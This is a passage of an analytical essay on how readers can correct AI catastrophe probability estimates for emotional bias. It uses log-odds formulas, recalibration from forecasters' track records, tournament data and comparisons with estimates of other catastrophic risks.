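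Valentine suggests that a baby whom nobody comforted may grow into an adult with a pain that predates words, and can express it only by describing the world as horrifying. When friends agree that it is horrifying, the person feels heard but not comforted, and so has to "cry louder". A community of such people would sound more and more desperate regardless of what was happening in AI. Valentine repeats a friend's comparison to a Shepard tone, which seems to rise in pitch forever but is really looping.

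He believes that AI poses a real problem, finds some of the logic sound, and isn't sure that his explanation is true. He also concedes that the explanation would be hard to disprove, and that people who are confident in their analysis can reasonably ignore it. He proposes that if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as it did in mid-2025, the community should stop and ask whether emotion is behind its focus on doom.

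Several commenters objected to the date. One wrote that people with fairly short timelines mostly expected transformative AI around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would fit roughly 80% of registered predictions. Another said pessimism depends only secondarily on dates. If 2028 looked like 2025, people should expect advanced AI later, but they would have learned little about how dangerous it will be when it comes. This commenter compared waiting to see whether superintelligence kills anyone to pulling the trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded. A slowdown in algorithmic progress despite widespread use of capable coding software would be better news, as would progress that needed ever more computing power.

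Valentine answered that they were addressing a different question. He wanted to know what people would observe if distress, rather than the evidence, were producing the pessimism. His one suggestion was that forecasts of when AI will arrive would keep turning out too early. He thought this test would be slow and noisy, but it is the right kind because it looks for a repeated error in one direction.

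Some comments in the thread suggest that estimates also respond to evidence. An *AI 2027* co-author, whose scenario of very rapid progress went viral that year, said his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year. Another commenter found it "really nice, psychologically" to have timelines lengthening again, a feeling that followed the change in estimate. A third person had predicted in the mid-2000s that superintelligence would arrive between 2035 and 2045, gave up on that by about 2018 because progress was slow, and returned to it after seeing GPT-3.5. These are only a few people's accounts of themselves, but estimates that expressed nothing except old distress probably wouldn't become less alarming after good news. A reader can check whether any source's estimates have changed in this way.

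Valentine's theory also doesn't help a reader decide which source to correct, because it could explain the engineer's calm as easily as the researcher's panic. If people suppress the fear of death, some of them might do so by refusing to take any talk of extinction seriously. In a discussion of an earlier post by Valentine, one commenter worried that their own lack of strong feeling might mean they didn't really believe in the risk.

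His parents' list of failed predictions deserves more weight, because it is a comparison class and needs no theory about babies. But the list is limited, because nobody could have compiled it if a prediction of human extinction had come true. Even if Valentine is right about the community as a whole, he doesn't say how much distress adds to anyone's estimate. His test may also become unusable, because the breakthroughs Mills reported in November 2026 make it hard to imagine January 2028 feeling like mid-2025.

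### A formula for the discount

A reader who suspects bias without being sure of it needs a way to adjust partially. It helps to divide the source's number into parts:

reported log-odds = well-informed log-odds + bias + noise

The well-informed value is the estimate that someone with the source's information, but no bias or noise, would give. This division into a well-informed value, bias and noise simplifies one in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), which uses coin tosses to explain it. Suppose forecasters must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads, which is 25%. One forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and says 36%, which is bias. Another hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first of the two, and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The errors in these forecasts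 are only noise, because the forecasts average the correct 25%.

Satopää and colleagues measure these parts on the probit scale, which is based on the normal curve, but log-odds are similar enough for this purpose. They also remark that people can easily explain bias by a flaw in someone's character but have no such explanation for noise. This is a good reason to be wary when fear seems to explain a high estimate perfectly. The estimate may instead reflect noise, in which case the source would have given a different number on another day.

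The reader can then combine the report with their own view:

new log-odds = prior + k × (report − expected bias − prior)

Here "prior" means the reader's log-odds before hearing from the source, and k is the fraction of the remaining gap that the reader should close:

k = S² / (S² + N² + B²)

S, N and B are standard deviations. S measures the reader's uncertainty about the well-informed value, N measures the spread of the noise, and B measures the reader's uncertainty about the bias. The formula assumes that the value, the noise and the bias are independent and normally distributed. If the reader's 5% came partly from the same researcher's posts, the formula counts the researcher's view twice.

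Suppose, for illustration, that S and N are both 1.5. A reader at 5% then thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the well-informed value is between 1.2% and 19%. In log-odds, the reader's 5% is −2.94 and the researcher's 50% is 0. With no bias, k is one half, so the reader moves halfway to the researcher's estimate, to −1.47, or 18.7%.

Now suppose the reader expects fear to have added 1 unit to the researcher's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Without fear, the researcher would have said 27%. The reader moves halfway from 5% to 27% in log-odds and arrives at 12.2%. Removing one unit of bias from the report lowers the reader's answer by only half a unit, because the reader moves only halfway toward the report.

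Suppose instead that the reader suspects bias but has no idea which way it goes, and models it with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The reader then subtracts nothing, but k falls to 0.41, so the report gets less weight and the reader's estimate ends at 14.9%. Under the formula, about 1.2 units of the 2.94-unit gap come from real information, 1.2 from noise and 0.5 from bias.

The engineer's 0.1% gets the same treatment, with the expected bias now pointing down.

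| What the reader assumes about bias | After the distressed source's 50% | After the untroubled source's 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 unit, in the direction of the emotion | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| Unknown direction, standard deviation 1 | 14.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 unit in the direction of the emotion, give or take 1 | 10.4% | 1.5% |

The correction looks much bigger for the researcher in percentage points, but a bias of 1 unit changes the reader's final odds by a factor of 1.65 in either case. Someone who thinks the difference between 18.7% and 12.2% is important, but sees 0.7% and 1.2% as both "small", will end up correcting only the distressed source.

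These figures are midpoints, so the reader thinks the well-informed value is as likely to be above them as below. For a decision that needs a single probability, the average over the whole range is better. It is higher than the midpoint because the range extends more percentage points above the midpoint than below it. After the researcher's report, the average is about 23% with no bias and 16% with a bias of 1.

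The formula also shows how much bias a reader must assume to ignore a source completely. A reader who stays at 5% after hearing the researcher's 50% must believe that fear multiplied the researcher's odds by 19, and one who stays there after hearing the engineer's 0.1% must believe that calm divided the engineer's odds by 53. Otherwise, the reader must treat the estimate as pure noise or already be certain of the 5%.

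A reader who is nearly certain of their own view will discount the researcher's estimate heavily, even without correcting for bias. If the reader's S is 0.5 instead of 1.5, the researcher's 50% moves them only from 5% to 6.6%. This reduces the researcher's influence more than the correction for fear does, and it comes close to dogmatic dismissal unless the reader has good grounds for such confidence. The reader might ask why they trust their own 5% before working out how frightened the researcher is.

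### When the distress follows from the estimate

So far the reader has simply assumed a bias. Whether seeing distress gives any reason to assume one depends on what caused it. Take the extreme case, in which distress comes entirely from the estimate. Say that 80% of people who believe the risk is 50% are visibly upset, whether or not they are right. A well-informed value of 5% and one of 50% would then be equally good at explaining why this researcher is upset. In symbols:

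P(distress | report, well-informed value) = P(distress | report)

Once the reader knows the report, the distress adds no information, so the discount for it is zero. With the inputs above, the reader's estimate should stay at 18.7%. The engineer's calm also adds no information if it comes entirely from believing that the risk is 0.1%.

Distress is a reason to adjust an estimate only if temperament, or some other outside cause, affects both the distress and the estimate. Suppose that among people who estimate 50%, half have an anxious temperament that has added 1 unit to their estimate, and half have no bias. Suppose also that 90% of the anxious half are visibly distressed, compared with 60% of the others. Before seeing how the researcher feels, the reader should estimate about 15.2%. Seeing distress raises the chance of an anxious temperament from 50% to 60% and lowers the reader's estimate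 to 14.5%. Seeing calm would lower that chance to 20% and raise the reader's estimate to 17.2%.

The distress itself therefore shifts the estimate by less than one percentage point in this example, because it is common in both groups. Emotion is more informative when it doesn't match the estimate. Someone who cheerfully says 50% may have a sunny temperament, and if that lowers their estimates, the right correction is upwards. Someone terrified who still says 0.1% may have a temperament that raises their estimates, in which case the corrected figure would be even lower. Readers who discount for emotion tend to make neither correction, since an alarming number from a cheerful person doesn't look biased.

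### The unmeasured inputs

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured the ones that matter most: how many log-odds units fear adds to a catastrophe estimate, how many calm removes, how much these effects vary between people, and what share of visible distress comes from the estimate itself. To measure them, researchers would need estimates from the same people at times when their mood had changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

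Satopää and colleagues give some sense of how large bias and noise are on other topics. They used forecasts of world events made in a four-year tournament, 30 days before each question closed, and coded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. In a comparison across 140 questions, forecasters working alone without training had a bias of 0.36 towards predicting change, while superforecasters had a bias of −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. In log-odds, the untrained forecasters' bias is roughly 0.7, and the standard deviation of the noise is roughly 2 for them and 1.4 for superforecasters.

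By that standard, the noise of 1.5 in the examples is modest. The bias of 1 is large, since it exceeds the untrained forecasters' average bias from all causes, and emotion presumably accounts for only part of that average. But those forecasters learned within months whether they were right. People who estimate the chance of human extinction never get that correction, so their biases could be much bigger. Satopää and colleagues found that eliminating noise would have improved accuracy about twice as much as eliminating bias. Someone who wants better catastrophe estimates might therefore learn more from checking how much each person's number would change if they produced it again from scratch than from checking who is frightened.

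Even these figures are averages for groups, and the model can't estimate an individual forecaster's bias. Satopää and colleagues call separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event "difficult, arguably impossible", and a catastrophe estimate is such a forecast. To learn how biased one source is, a reader needs that source's forecasts of other events, preferably ones whose outcomes are already known.

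## Can a source's track record show how far to correct an estimate?

Most people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have also predicted other things, such as which exams AI would pass by 2025. If those predictions consistently erred in one direction, a reader can measure the bias and correct for it instead of guessing it from the source's mood.

### Scoring old forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the standard benchmark of 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. Scoring lower than that isn't impressive in itself, because some questions are easy. The essay *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* imagines a forecaster whose score of 0.085 on the website Metaculus sounds excellent but can't be judged without knowing how hard the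 questions were. Anyone can score close to zero by giving a 1% chance to each of a hundred unlikely disasters.

The score also mixes two abilities. Suppose a source has made 100 forecasts about bad events, and a reader sorts them into a calibration table:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 10% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

At both the 90% and 10% levels, 70% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50% and scored 0.01 each, while the other 30% scored 0.81 each. The Brier score is therefore 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. But events the source put at 90% happened more than twice as often as those it put at 10%, so it can tell likely events from unlikely ones, and a reader who rejected it because of its score would lose useful information. With the same judgement but more modest forecasts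 of 70% and 30%, the source would have scored 0.21.

Discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, is separate from calibration. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the usual ways of splitting the Brier score into these two parts suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. They don't carry over easily to forecasts on mixed topics and time spans, which make up most people's records on AI.

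### From a calibration table to a correction

Recalibration changes a source's new forecasts by a rule fitted to the old ones. A common rule is a straight line in log-odds:

logit p′ = a + c × logit p

Here "logit" means log-odds, p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one. The number a moves every forecast in the same direction. The number c pulls forecasts towards 50% if it is below 1 and pushes them away from 50% if it is above 1.

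In the table, 90% (log-odds 2.20) should have been 70% (log-odds 0.85), and 10% (log-odds −2.20) should have been 30% (log-odds −0.85). The line through both points has intercept a = 0 and slope c = 0.85/2.20, or about 0.39. This source is badly overconfident but not gloomy, because gloom about bad events would make the intercept negative.

That reading works only if "yes" always means the bad outcome. For example, a pessimist might give 70% to each of 40 bad events and 30% to each of 40 good ones, with half of each group happening. In a calibration table, this looks like overconfidence in both directions. If the reader rephrases the good events as bad ones, so that "peace talks succeed" becomes "peace talks fail", the pessimist has given 70% to each of 80 bad events, of which 40 happened. The apparent overconfidence is a consistent bias of 0.85 log-odds units toward the bad outcome.

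### Extreme probabilities and short records

The rule with c = 0.39 turns 99% into 85%, which seems sensible. It also turns an untroubled source's 0.1% into 6.5%, a 65-fold increase, although the rule is based on forecasts that never went below 10%. In log-odds, 0.1% is about three times as far from zero as any forecast in the record, and the reader has no evidence that the relationship stays linear that far out.

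Even if it does, chance affects the slope. The last column of this table gives the 95% range for each corrected figure after 100 forecasts, if a is known to be zero.

| Stated | Corrected | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 71% to 94% |
| 90% | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 10% | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 1% | 15% | 6.5% to 29% |
| 0.1% | 6.5% | 1.8% to 21% |

The estimate of a is uncertain too. With 20 resolved forecasts, ten at each level, its 95% range runs from about −1 to +1, so a reader couldn't tell an unbiased source from one whose fear nearly triples the odds. With 100 forecasts the range is about ±0.4, and narrowing it to ±0.2 takes almost 500. These figures assume independent outcomes. Ten forecasts about AI exams in one year may give only as much information as two or three independent ones, because a single strong model can pass all the exams. A hundred resolved forecasts is a reasonable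 minimum for a rough correction, and most public figures have far fewer.

### A correction for pessimistic experts

Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists about American democracy. It collected their probabilities for 69 clearly bad events, such as election disputes leading to violence that kills more than ten people. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares these probabilities with what happened. The experts' average probability was about 45%, but only 22% of the events occurred.

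The experts' error varied with the probability they gave. Their estimates below 10% were close, averaging 5% for events that happened 3% of the time. But events they put at 40% to 50% happened less than 25% of the time, and those they put above 90% happened only 61% of the time. A reader who knew only the last figure, and assumed the experts were equally overconfident at the bottom of the scale, would have wrongly raised 5% to about 39%, the share of events rated above 90% that didn't happen.

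Little corrected the experts' median forecasts with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve lowers 50% to 14%, which divides the odds by about six, and 70% to 41%, but barely changes the highest forecasts. The same approach cut the average squared error of individual forecasts from 0.20 to 0.14. Little seems to have measured this gain on the events used to fit the curve, so it would probably be smaller on new events. Bright Line Watch still applied a pessimism correction to its experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

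Experts who rated American democracy lowest overstated the chance of bad events the most, and their forecasts were barely more accurate than answering 50% to everything. This may not show that distressed sources need a discount, because every event on the list was bad and most didn't happen, so anyone who gave low numbers would have scored well, whether from insight or optimism. According to Little, the surveys asked about too few neutral or positive events to allow a comparison.

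### Cooke's classical model

Waiting for forecasts to resolve can take years. The classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed, shortens the wait by testing experts on quantities whose true values the organiser knows and they don't. It has four steps:

1. For each quantity, the expert gives a low figure that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
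2. The organiser counts how many true values fall below the low figure, between the low figure and the median, between the median and the high figure, and above the high figure. A well-calibrated expert should average 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
3. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would miss those shares by at least this much through bad luck.
4. The organiser multiplies this by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are. The product is the expert's weight, though anyone below a chosen calibration cutoff gets no weight at all.

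Suppose two experts each give a low, median and high figure for the damage from each of ten past cyberattacks. For the first expert, one true value falls below the low figure, four between the low figure and the median, four between the median and the high figure, and one above the high figure, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert overestimates the damage, so four true values fall below the low figure, five between it and the median, and one above the median, which gives a score of 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 400 times the second's weight.

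Nearly all of the second expert's errors are overestimates, so lowering the estimates might have made them quite accurate. The classical model only reduces the expert's weight.

The model has been used often. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed data from 530 experts on 580 test questions from their own fields. Someone weighing estimates of AI catastrophe could similarly test sources with questions about AI companies' revenue or the number of AI-enabled attacks last year. But it is far from clear that people who answer these questions well are also good at judging whether humanity will survive.

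### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One tournament has directly compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of extinction risk. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

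By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute analysed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Among them were four about how well AI would do on particular tests and competitions, and on all four it did better than most participants had expected:

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
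|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts, who were more worried about extinction than the superforecasters, also underestimated AI progress by less. But they overestimated climate technology by more. The median expert expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. So expecting more change made the experts more accurate only where the change happened. Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, so this is a difference between groups, not a trait of any one person.

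The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. They clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Failing to beat the formulas counts less against them than it might seem to, because a formula that always predicts no change would be right about human extinction every time until extinction happened.

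The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. If high estimates of extinction risk came mainly from poor judgement, the most worried participants should have done worse on the short-run questions, but neither they nor the least worried did. This is weak evidence, because an accuracy score based on at most 38 questions depends a lot on luck, which would hide a modest correlation. The tournament also didn't measure how participants felt.

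Participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. The institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliability on distant questions. It might be, but people with typical views can more easily guess the typical view, so the finding may partly reflect that high estimates were unusual. The expert sample was also unusual because, as one reader of the results noted, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

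### Scores from 2026

Worried forecasters have since been tested too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's predictions of that year's developments. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better than human workers would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

If fear had inflated the group's forecasts, they should have been too high. On five tests of AI ability, the median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too high once and too low twice. The group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and they reached $30.4 billion. On three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in a particular area, the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three increases happened. The group most clearly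 overestimated other people's concern. It expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Other worried forecasters have predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario of very rapid progress against events. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI can finish 80% of the time, and found that the scenario's figures were more than 100 times too long. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on whether one looks at tests or at messy real work.

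Calmer forecasters have mostly made the opposite error, underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders expected advances slightly too soon, and what they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, that year. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites this as an example of such forecasters underestimating AI every year.

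There is much less data on individual forecasters. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known predictions. Five had been settled by September, and one of those had come true. The four misses include Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. All four overestimated how quickly AI would advance. But the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold. A reader who relied on it would conclude that people overestimate AI, while Todd's comparison suggests the opposite.

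### Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to develop and popularise the argument that AI could cause human extinction. By 2022 he was close to certain that it would, and wrote that the most people could hope for was to "die with dignity". In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that Yudkowsky's track record gave readers no reason to trust his estimate more than they would trust any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time.

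Two of Garfinkel's six examples are failed predictions with dates. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the world would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The third example comes from a 2008 debate, in which Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers creating a superintelligence in a basement with little computing power. In the other three, Garfinkel accused him of overrating two arguments for AI risk and of not taking his past mistakes into account.

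In both cases he expected dramatic technology too soon and too confidently, but only the nanotechnology prediction was dire. The one about his own team was hopeful, because he wanted superintelligence to arrive in time to save the world from nanotechnology. A reader who lowered his estimates to allow for despair would therefore be correcting a different error from the one in his record.

Nobody can calculate a or c from these examples either. Garfinkel described them as "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. A list of someone's mistakes doesn't show how often they are wrong, and most of these predictions came without probabilities.

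Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that this method penalizes anyone who says something new. He wrote that people without a mixed record mostly have no record, because they never made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but wanted to correct for that and still give his views considerable weight. For example, a reader might assume Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be and give his corrected views about 30% of the total weight. Ngo also thought that a thinker's main value lies in finding the right considerations rather than exact probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the probabilities matter a great deal for decisions. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic is almost pointless, but if the chance is 50%, preventing it keeps half its value.

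Ngo's approach makes better use of the record because he and Garfinkel agree on the direction of the error, which a reader can then correct for. But the size of the correction is a guess, and the result depends on how the reader applies it. Halving an estimate of 99.99% gives 50%, while the log-odds rule with c = 0.39 gives 97%.

Events since 2022 have not vindicated either side. The best AI systems still depend on enormous computing power, which counts against the idea that a few programmers in a basement could build advanced AI. But superforecasters, who offered a more sober view of AI, badly underestimated its progress in mathematics. Yudkowsky's central prediction has not resolved, and if it came true, nobody would be alive to add it to his track record.

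The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, has long argued that fears of a sudden AI takeover are overblown. Hanson put more emphasis than Yudkowsky on computing power and data, and Garfinkel thinks the following decade fitted Hanson's view better. But Hanson praised CYC, a project to build AI by entering common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points. A critic who collected only Hanson's mistakes could make him look unreliable too, but still wouldn't know how far to raise Hanson's estimate of the risk.

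### Does anyone have a record on extinction?

After Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% in September 2026, several writers argued that such numbers are meaningless. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wrote that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, and that Hubinger's was backed by neither. Epidemiologists could compare COVID with earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that combining many baseless numbers produces a single baseless number. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalled that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting, a method that is not much help when the event is human extinction.

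In the 2022 tournament's public survey, people's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage. One of the institute's staff thought the format probably had less effect on tournament participants, but had no figures for them. If the wording of a question can change someone's answer by a factor of a million, there is little point in correcting that answer for fear.

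Still, the critics overstate their case. In the tournament, the educated public scored as badly on short-run questions as a participant at the 3rd percentile, which counts against Shendruk's claim that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. If the lack of past cases makes an estimate of 10% meaningless, it makes 0.1% meaningless too. Gold says that AI "poses serious risks" and wants people to give warnings without numbers, but a reader can't tell whether "serious" means 0.01% or 30%.

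The best reply is to score whatever can be scored. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept much of the criticism, admitting that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Harford describes a newer project, involving Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of different sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. Forecasts of the smaller disasters can be checked against events, and may help people judge the risk of larger ones. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* likewise asks its expert panel about smaller AI harms and losses from cybercrime. More of the 2022 tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general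 intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

A reader can already split an estimate into parts and correct only the parts for which the source has a track record. Suppose an untroubled source gives a 10% chance that AI will surpass people by 2035 and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, or 0.5% overall. If the source's past forecasts of AI progress gave odds a third as high as they should have been, the 10% becomes 25% and the overall estimate becomes 1.25%. Suppose a distressed source gives 80% and 50%, or 40% overall, but its past odds of rapid progress were three times too high. The 80% becomes 57% and the overall estimate becomes 29%.

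Neither correction affects the 5% or the 50%, where these two sources disagree most. The chance of catastrophe once such AI exists depends partly on how governments and companies respond, and a source with a good record on technology may not be good at predicting that. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of the technical predictions held up, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not.

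## Does a source who expects AI catastrophe expect other catastrophes too?

Few sources have made enough forecasts with known outcomes for a reader to measure their bias. But a reader can compare a source's estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids with the usual figures without waiting for outcomes. If the estimates are all far higher, the source may have a gloomy temperament, in which case their AI estimate is probably too high as well. If they are all far lower, the source may be too cheerful about AI.

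### Worry about AI and worry about asteroids

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute described the risk estimates as "highly correlated across topics", but its announcement gives no coefficients, which a reader would need to decide how much to correct a source's estimate.

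A source who expects AI catastrophe can reasonably think some other catastrophes more likely too, since AI could help someone design a virus. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, therefore looked at tournament forecasts of a risk that AI should barely affect, the chance that an asteroid, a supervolcano or another natural event kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third of respondents most worried about AI put the chance at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%.

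Clancy takes this as a sign of general pessimism or optimism, and thinks the pessimists are more likely to be wrong. Pessimistic people may choose to study catastrophes and become experts, and they won't necessarily learn from their work that they are too pessimistic, whereas superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail. Partly for this reason, Clancy puts the chance that the superforecasters are right and the experts wrong at about three in four.

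The fourteenfold gap suggests a general tendency, but we can't tell from it which estimate is mistaken. Geologists often estimate that the largest class of volcanic eruption happens roughly once every 17,000 years, which gives a chance of about 0.5% by 2100. Nobody knows whether the share of these eruptions that would kill a tenth of humanity is closer to three in ten or one in fifty. If volcanoes were the only danger, the right estimate would be about 0.14% in the first case and 0.01% in the second.

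Clancy also cites a rare case in which experts' pessimism about another danger could be checked against what happened. A 2014 report by Gary Ackerman collected experts' probabilities that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges added up to 2.75 expected attacks, and apparently one happened. But even if 2.75 was the right expectation, there was about a one-in-four chance of one attack or none.

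### Subtracting the general tendency

Suppose the frightened researcher who gives 50% for AI catastrophe also gives 5% for each of two other risks, and a comparison group's median estimate for each is 1%. In log-odds, 5% is −2.94 and 1% is −4.60, so the researcher is about 1.65 above the group on both. The 50% AI estimate has log-odds of zero, so subtracting 1.65 gives −1.65, or 16%.

The relaxed engineer who gives 0.1% for AI catastrophe might give 0.2% for the same two risks. That is 1.62 log-odds units below the group's estimate, and adding 1.62 to the log-odds of the engineer's AI estimate raises it to 0.5%.

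Removing the whole gap usually overcorrects. A source may be above the median on two risks because they tend to give high estimates in general, or because of their particular opinions about those two. If estimates of different risks were uncorrelated, the researcher's views on nuclear war would be no evidence of their bias on AI. If every pair of risks has the same correlation r, and estimates are equally spread on each risk, the share of the average gap to remove after two comparisons is 2r / (1 + r).

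| Correlation between risks | Share of gap removed | Researcher's 50% becomes | Engineer's 0.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 37% | 0.17% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% | 0.29% |
| 0.8 | 89% | 19% | 0.42% |
| 1 | all | 16% | 0.50% |

These figures also assume that the general tendency is pure error. If half of it reflects real knowledge about how disasters happen, the reader should make only half the shift, which at a correlation of 0.5 lowers the researcher's estimate to 37% instead of 25%. A reader who makes this correction shouldn't then subtract more for visible fear, unless the fear suggests a bias that the other estimates don't capture.

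The full subtraction removes almost all of the disagreement about AI between the tournament's groups. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 3%, a gap of 2.1 units. For nuclear war, according to figures quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, superforecasters gave 0.074% and the domain experts 0.55%, a gap of 2.0 units. Subtracting 2.0 units from the AI experts' 3% leaves 0.4%.

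But specialists in each field answered for their own risk, so this isn't one group being gloomy about everything. Worried people may choose to specialise in whatever worries them, as Clancy suggests, or specialists may know of dangers that generalists miss. Either way, the gap between experts and superforecasters was much wider for AI than for nuclear risk in percentage points but only slightly wider in log-odds, which gives little support to the idea that AI attracts unusually fearful people.

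### Where the comparison misleads

AI may itself cause other catastrophes. Clancy argues that biological weapons have long been hard to make because they require specialist skill, and that language models could lower that barrier. A source who agrees should give a higher figure for engineered pandemics because of their view of AI, and a reader who treats that figure as a sign of gloom is marking them down for being consistent. Conversely, someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2040 should give a lower chance of nuclear war by 2100, because there may be no people alive to start one after 2040.

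Natural disasters avoid both problems fairly well, but their probabilities are so small that people's habits with small numbers can affect the result more than anything else does. For example, a source who never writes anything below 1% would give 1% for an asteroid disaster when the group's median is 0.01%. The gap is 4.6 units of log-odds, and subtracting it would turn an AI estimate of 50% into 1%, although the habit had no influence on the 50%. Other people answer zero. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, 7 of 163 tournament forecasters did so for extinction from AI and 10 of 161 for extinction from nuclear war. Zero has no finite log-odds, so the method doesn't work for these answers.

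Natural pandemics may be a better comparison, because they depend less on AI than engineered ones do and the estimates are not so tiny. In *The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, and disagreed only about things that had never happened. That would be evidence against temperament as the cause of the disagreement, since a gloomy person should be gloomy about familiar dangers too.

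The pandemic figures support this less than Alexander suggests. Clancy gives the medians for a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100:

| Type of pandemic | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.62% | 8.14% | 0.86 |
| Genetically engineered | 4% | 10.25% | 1.01 |

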